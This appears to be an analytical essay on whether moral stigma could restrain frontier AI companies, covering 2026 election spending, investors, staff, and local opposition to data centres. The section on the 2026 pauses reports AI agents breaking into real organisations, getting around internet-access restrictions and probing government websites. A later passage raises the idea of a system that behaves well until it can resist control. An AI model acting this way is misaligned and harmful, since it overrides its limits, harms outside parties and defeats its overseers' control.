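NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners also disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect,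 who later endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

The industry's supporters seem to have known that AI was unpopular. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate for promoting "American technology investment" in the race with China and did not mention AI directly. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The Intercept's reporter thinks the industry held back once it saw how voters felt. The networks may also have spent more on primaries because money has more influence when fewer people vote.

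Money is most useful for blocking laws. A bill on AI generally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so the industry can stop one by keeping a minority of senators on its side. Many voters dislike AI, but HR NEWS notes that it does not yet rank in polls among the issues that decide their votes.

Campaigners who want to stigmatize frontier AI cannot expect much help from Public First. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, a frontier developer. The network may support safety rules, but it is unlikely to pay for a campaign that would discredit its main donor.

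### Where AI companies are exposed

In a 2023 discussion of Geoffrey Miller's proposal for a moral backlash, a critic pointed out that pornography is a huge industry even though people look down on it. Miller replied that someone can make a pornographic film with a few people and a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment. Advanced AI requires a lot of capital, skilled developers and computing power, so disapproval can take effect at more points.

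Investors are one such place. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that Anthropic's prospectus warned that its brand faces "heightened scrutiny" over its effects on society and the environment, and that some investors may stay away for that reason. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone has stayed away.

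Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. They closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Before the listing, the valuation under discussion had fallen from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. But investors were reacting to the company's finances and to doubts about whether borrowed money spent on data centres would earn a quick return. They could have these concerns without any moral objection to AI.

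Shareholders who object to Anthropic's plans cannot outvote its management, because the seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Berk and van Binsbergen advised ethical investors to buy shares in objectionable companies and vote, but at Anthropic those investors could only embarrass the founders.

Insurers may have more influence. Anthropic also warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An insurer that refuses coverage for this reason does so to avoid losing money, but its refusal could restrain a company as much as moral disapproval would.

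AI staff are scarce, and their disapproval has clearly affected an AI executive. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and brings in over $6.6 million in annual revenue for each of them. After Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for the group that he dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it. OpenAI's employees had leverage over Brockman because the company needs them, and he could give in without changing any product. They were objecting to a political donation, so the case is weaker evidence about whether they would refuse to build a more powerful model.

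Customers can leave too, but they usually go to another AI company. At the end of February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, and campaigners urged subscribers to cancel. Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The boycott may have shown OpenAI that it can lose customers over military contracts, but it also sent customers to a competitor building equally advanced models.

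### Local opposition to data centres

Data centres are the most exposed part of the industry because they need land, electricity and local permission. Several organisations count the projects that opponents have affected, but they use different definitions.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed. Heatmap, an energy news organisation, counts cancellations after sustained local opposition, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports Heatmap's figures. The organisation Relae counts projects that community resistance stopped, as McLaren (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations double*.

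| Months of 2026 | Counted by | Outcome | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

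The rows show no steady trend, since Data Center Watch's figures fell in the second quarter and the two counts for the third differ by a factor of two. But Relae's total of 16 is more than double the seven it recorded a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 by refusing permission or through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Heatmap's total for the year to September is $260 billion, about a third of what the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. But the cancelled projects would have taken years to build, and a developer may propose a similar one elsewhere, so we cannot simply subtract one figure from the other. Some popular estimates were also too high. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute a widely repeated claim that delays or cancellations would affect half of the data-centre capacity due in the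 United States in 2026. They trace it to an article about the industry's dependence on electrical parts from China, not protests.

Opponents can also lose after winning a vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* that residents in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but that construction began weeks later.

Much of this opposition is about local nuisances and would exist even if nobody thought AI was wrong. Stigma would better explain opposition that followed a company from place to place. Anthropic seems to expect some of this, as it told investors that opponents had become more organised across jurisdictions and that its fame might draw attention to projects linked to it. Mint's *Anthropic IPO faces AI, data centre backlash* (2026) reports that investors asked Anthropic's finance chief what would happen if construction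 slowed.

### An illustration: what if capital cost more?

Studies of shunned shares differ widely on how much extra return investors demand from disreputable companies. If Anthropic had to raise the $69.8 billion it owes over the next year from investors who wanted a higher return than they do now, we could compare the extra cost with its sales growth. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or $21.6 billion a year.

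The calculation multiplies the amount raised by the increase in the required return. An increase of one percentage point on $69.8 billion comes to about $0.7 billion a year, or 3 percent of $21.6 billion. The last column applies the same increases to the $745 billion that the data-centre owners expected to spend in 2026.

| Increase in required return | Extra yearly cost to Anthropic | Share of Anthropic's revenue growth | Extra yearly cost to data-centre owners |
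|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 points (Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate) | $3 million | 0.01% | $34 million |
| 1 point | $0.7 billion | 3% | $7.5 billion |
| 3 points (roughly what Hong and Kacperczyk found) | $2.1 billion | 10% | $22.4 billion |
| 10 points (near-universal shunning) | $7 billion | 32% | $74.5 billion |

These figures are illustrative and probably exaggerate the immediate effect. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, so it could pay the whole $69.8 billion without raising more from investors. Some of its debt already yields about 8.5 percent a year, so lenders already did not consider it a safe borrower.

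The longer-term effect could be larger. If Anthropic had to finance all $895 billion of its commitments at a rate three percentage points higher, it would pay about $27 billion more a year. Despite its revenue, the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A stigmatized AI company could probably afford higher financing costs while its sales were growing this fast, but might be in serious trouble if that growth stopped. A town council, by contrast, can stop a project by refusing a building permit, even if the developer can borrow cheaply.

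### What do the pauses of 2026 show?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work after security incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training on tasks) that it was using to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

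Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent in training that had got around restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

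Stigma is one possible reason for these decisions, but three others explain them more simply. A company has an interest in controlling its own software, because an agent that attacks strangers might also harm its customers. It also faces liability, and advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. The third reason is government scrutiny. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack began in September, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

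The way the companies paused also fits these explanations better. Both stopped particular kinds of training or testing, kept selling their existing products and treated the problem as one that better safeguards could fix. A company that regarded frontier AI as shameful would not be working out how to resume training it. Fear of disgrace may still have made the companies act faster or announce more. Stronger evidence of stigma would be a long, expensive pause by a company that had suffered no incident and whose rivals kept going.

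Anthropic has not promised a slowdown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei said at the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. These two positions will conflict if a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own.

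The pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. Two leading developers stopped some valuable work for weeks, and neither collapsed. But a developer loses far less by pausing for a few weeks than by giving up a line of research.

### Side effects of stigmatizing AI

Stigma may drive out AI companies' most conscientious staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His departure helped the campaign, since a warning from a former employee is harder to dismiss. But Coxon seems to have left on his own judgement, not because others shunned him, so his case shows only what kind of person stigma might drive out.

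Disapproval may also move work elsewhere. Anthropic is expanding its data centres abroad to depend less on the United States, where it sees a risk of moratoriums and new regulation, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. That may relieve an American town without reducing the world's computing power. The move would not necessarily make AI more dangerous, since the same company would still be training the models. The greater danger is that careful developers withdraw and customers turn to less careful ones, which is why campaigners ask for restrictions on every developer.

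A stigma that only one party supports is easier for the other to reject. In late 2025 nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Politicians have since divided over the most ambitious demands. Senator Bernie Sanders has urged the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Trump says opponents of data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

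The issue does not divide completely along party lines. Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Byron Donalds support some restrictions, and state legislators from both parties have proposed moratoriums on data centres. Campaigners have a practical reason to keep support in both parties, because Democrats do not have 60 votes in the Senate.

A very broad stigma could also attach to people who try to make AI safer. Safety researchers study advanced models, often work for the companies that build them, and sometimes make those models more useful to customers. If the public saw all such work as shameful, a ban might leave researchers less able to solve the problems that justified it.

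### Would accidents or job losses do more than moral argument?

Some philosophers think people will support a ban only after AI has visibly hurt them. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggest that preventing small accidents may be a mistake, because those accidents could persuade the public to stop more dangerous research. Sterri and Peder Skjelbred raise several objections in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that anyone may let people come to harm for a political purpose. A small accident may also look like a fault that engineers can fix, while a very large one may come too late. And a dangerous system might give no warning, behaving well until it was powerful enough to resist control.

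The incidents of 2026 support the second objection. Public worry about AI grew during the year, but the companies treated their failures as security problems, improved their safeguards and continued. Nobody was killed, and a break-in at a software company is easier to ignore than a child who lost a leg to a landmine.

Sterri and Skjelbred put more hope in opposition to job losses. If AI rapidly replaced workers in many countries, trade unions could demand a ban on further research, and small businesses might join them. Job losses are harder than accidents to dismiss as a technical fault, and unions have far more members than AI safety groups. One objection is that dangerous models might arrive before many people lost their jobs. The reply is that developers need to sell products to keep attracting investment, so automation should come first. Anthropic's sales support the claim that developers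 can raise money by selling AI for use at work, but we cannot infer from them how soon a model might become dangerous.

The strategy's weakness is that it requires sudden job losses. If the losses are gradual, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Stanford researchers found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but saw no widespread displacement. Those losses are serious for the people affected but may be too narrow to start a mass movement.

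Sterri and Skjelbred accept that their plan might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, so that workers become angry enough to act. They admit this is ethically dubious, and it could also help authoritarian politicians. The plan might fail if workers found out, since they would have little reason to trust allies who had wanted them to lose their jobs. Campaigners can organise workers who lose their jobs without helping to cause those losses.

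Campaigns also work better when they combine evidence of material harm with a moral argument. People who fear for their jobs or electricity bills may accept higher wages, retraining or a discount and stop opposing the research. Surgeons and survivors gave the landmine campaign its evidence of harm, but campaigners still had to persuade governments that no compensation would make the weapon acceptable.
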